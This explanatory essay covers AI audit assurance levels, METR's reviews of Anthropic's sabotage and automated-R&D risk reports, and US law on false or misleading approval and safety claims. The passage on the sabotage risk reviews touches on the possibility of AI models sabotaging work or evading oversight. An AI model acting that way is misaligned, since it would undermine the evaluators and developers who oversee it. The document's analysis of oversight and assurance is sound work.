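An evaluator with complete freedom to publish may still have relied on what the company told it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such reliance visible. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the model is, so auditors working at level 4 could conclude with great confidence that a model is dangerous.

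Suppose a developer claims that it never trained its model on an evaluator's test questions. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. It would probably have to accept the developer's description of the training data, though it could write new questions and check whether the model did worse on them. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company more broadly. It might read the training records and interview the engineers, but would still have to assume that the records were reasonably complete.

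An AAL-3 auditor would take even less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and procedures. It might compare the training records with computer logs to look for undisclosed runs. A company determined to deceive the auditor might still succeed. Only at AAL-4 can auditors rule out deception serious enough to matter. In this example, they would be confident that no secret training run had used the questions.

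Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level AI auditing had reached when they wrote, and AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible. METR's access at Anthropic since October 2026 looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. For now, any claim that an audit has ruled out deliberate deception by a leading AI company is almost certainly overstated.

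It would be useful if every audit report gave its level on the first page. However, developers might then advertise the level as if it were a safety rating, much as some companies advertise that their factory is registered.

### Checking a claim that METR reviewed a risk report

In October 2026 Anthropic said that METR had reviewed several of its risk reports over the past year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The statement, as reported, doesn't name the reports, but METR lists three such reviews from the year before the announcement, published in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, so the claim is true.

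Sometimes the developer makes this step unnecessary. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) announced the first of these reports and said they were releasing METR's independent review with it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has the same date and identifies the models as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The May 2026 review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report needs more careful reading and is a better test of what "METR reviewed it" can mean.

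METR reviewed only the section on the risk that AI might automate research and development, not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The conclusions cover Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and METR specifically excludes a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

There are also two versions of the review. The original covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April 2026. The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), takes into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends the original. In that version, METR had a significant complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it had none in the updated version.

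**Access.** Anthropic gave METR a private document containing an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress, and the questions from a staff survey. METR could also use material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions. For some of the survey evidence, METR saw only Anthropic's summaries. METR mostly reviewed Anthropic's argument, drawing on its own earlier tests of Claude models but running no new ones for this review.

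METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest estimate they could choose was a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model was unlikely to be able to do this.

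Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 participants who did not believe the model met the threshold and one missing answer. The updated review no longer includes this complaint. One missing answer probably didn't change the risk, but a reader could not have discovered the error from Anthropic's statement or from a short confirmation by METR.

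METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly because of evidence from elsewhere. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and the model had been in public use for months with no credible report of it automating dangerous research. The evidence from public use wasn't available when Anthropic released the model.

METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the private evidence out of its report. It also lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research is a good early warning for other fields, such as cyberattacks. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review because the two were still piloting the process, but it allowed publication without redactions. It had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable.

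A fair summary would be that METR reviewed one section of the February report, agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, and found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic could have quoted only the agreement about risk, and a critic only the finding about the evidence, and both quotations would have been accurate. METR's March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report similarly agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, while finding several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments (METR, 2026). It is therefore worth reading more than the conclusion of any METR review before repeating it.

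### When a false claim breaks the law

The law punishes some false approval claims, but mostly after the fact and on behalf of particular groups. In the United States, investors are the best protected of these groups. In May 2012, FDA staff recommended that AVEO Pharmaceuticals run a second trial of its kidney cancer drug because of concerns about deaths in the first. AVEO discussed the FDA's concerns with investors without revealing the recommendation, and raised $53 million by selling shares. The FDA's account came out in spring 2013, before a public meeting of outside advisers, and AVEO's share price fell sharply.

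The SEC sued AVEO in 2016. The company paid $4 million to settle, without admitting or denying the allegations, and a jury found its former finance chief liable two years later. The public had first learned of the FDA's recommendation from the FDA itself, and the SEC could then obtain AVEO's records. Investors could have done little to check AVEO's claims from the company's statements alone.

Sanofi won a case that looks similar at first. Its executives had said they were confident the FDA would approve Lemtrada, a drug for multiple sclerosis, but did not mention that the agency had repeatedly questioned the design of the drug's trials. Patients in those trials knew which drug they were getting, which can bias the results. The FDA refused approval in December 2013, and investors who would have been paid if approval had come in time sued the company.

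In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled for the company. Its executives apparently believed the opinions they gave, and the FDA had indicated that a large enough benefit might overcome the flaw in the trial design. The court thought sophisticated investors would expect a company and its regulator to discuss such problems. Expressing optimism does not oblige a company to disclose every doubt the FDA has raised. The FDA approved Lemtrada in November 2014, which shows that the optimism was not absurd, though the court did not need that fact to reach its decision.

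The two cases suggest how a court might treat an AI developer's claims. "We are confident that our model is safe" is an opinion, and it is hard to punish a developer for it unless the developer did not believe it or had no reasonable basis for it. "Outside evaluators found no serious problems" is a statement of fact that the evaluators' reports can disprove, which makes it riskier for the developer and more useful to everyone else.

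Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, including invented approvals. In 2017 it accused Moonlight Slumber, which sold baby mattresses, of displaying a "Green Safety Shield" that the company had created itself. The FTC also acts against certifiers. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, paid $200,000 after the FTC found that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it claimed to carry out.

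These penalties are modest. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking the order that follows. A dishonest company might reasonably expect to profit from a false seal for a year or two and then agree to remove it.

California's SB 53, an AI law in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. A developer that falsely said outside biologists had found no danger in its model could break this rule, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of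 these companies.

SB 53 is also narrow. Much like the FRONTIER Act, it defines a catastrophic risk by the harm that a single incident could do. It would probably not apply if a developer lied about an outside test of whether its chatbot harms lonely teenagers, because that harm would happen to one teenager at a time. The attorney general or the FTC would have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

### Where a company may stay silent

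A company that makes no claim faces much less legal risk. Under the *Macquarie* decision, a drug company can often stay silent about a refusal if no other rule requires it to disclose one. Selling shares to the public creates such duties, because the company must file a registration statement and can be liable for omitting facts that the law requires in it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported in early November 2026 that Anthropic planned to go public later that month. If it did, many more people would have the right to sue over its statements about risk.

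SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new advanced AI model to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators took part. The developer does not have to publish the evaluators' own reports. Smaller developers do not have to mention outside evaluators at all. If a large developer commissions a test of a lesser risk and dislikes the result, it can lawfully say nothing about the test, as long as this does not make its other statements misleading.

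SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years, during which investigators could later ask to see it.
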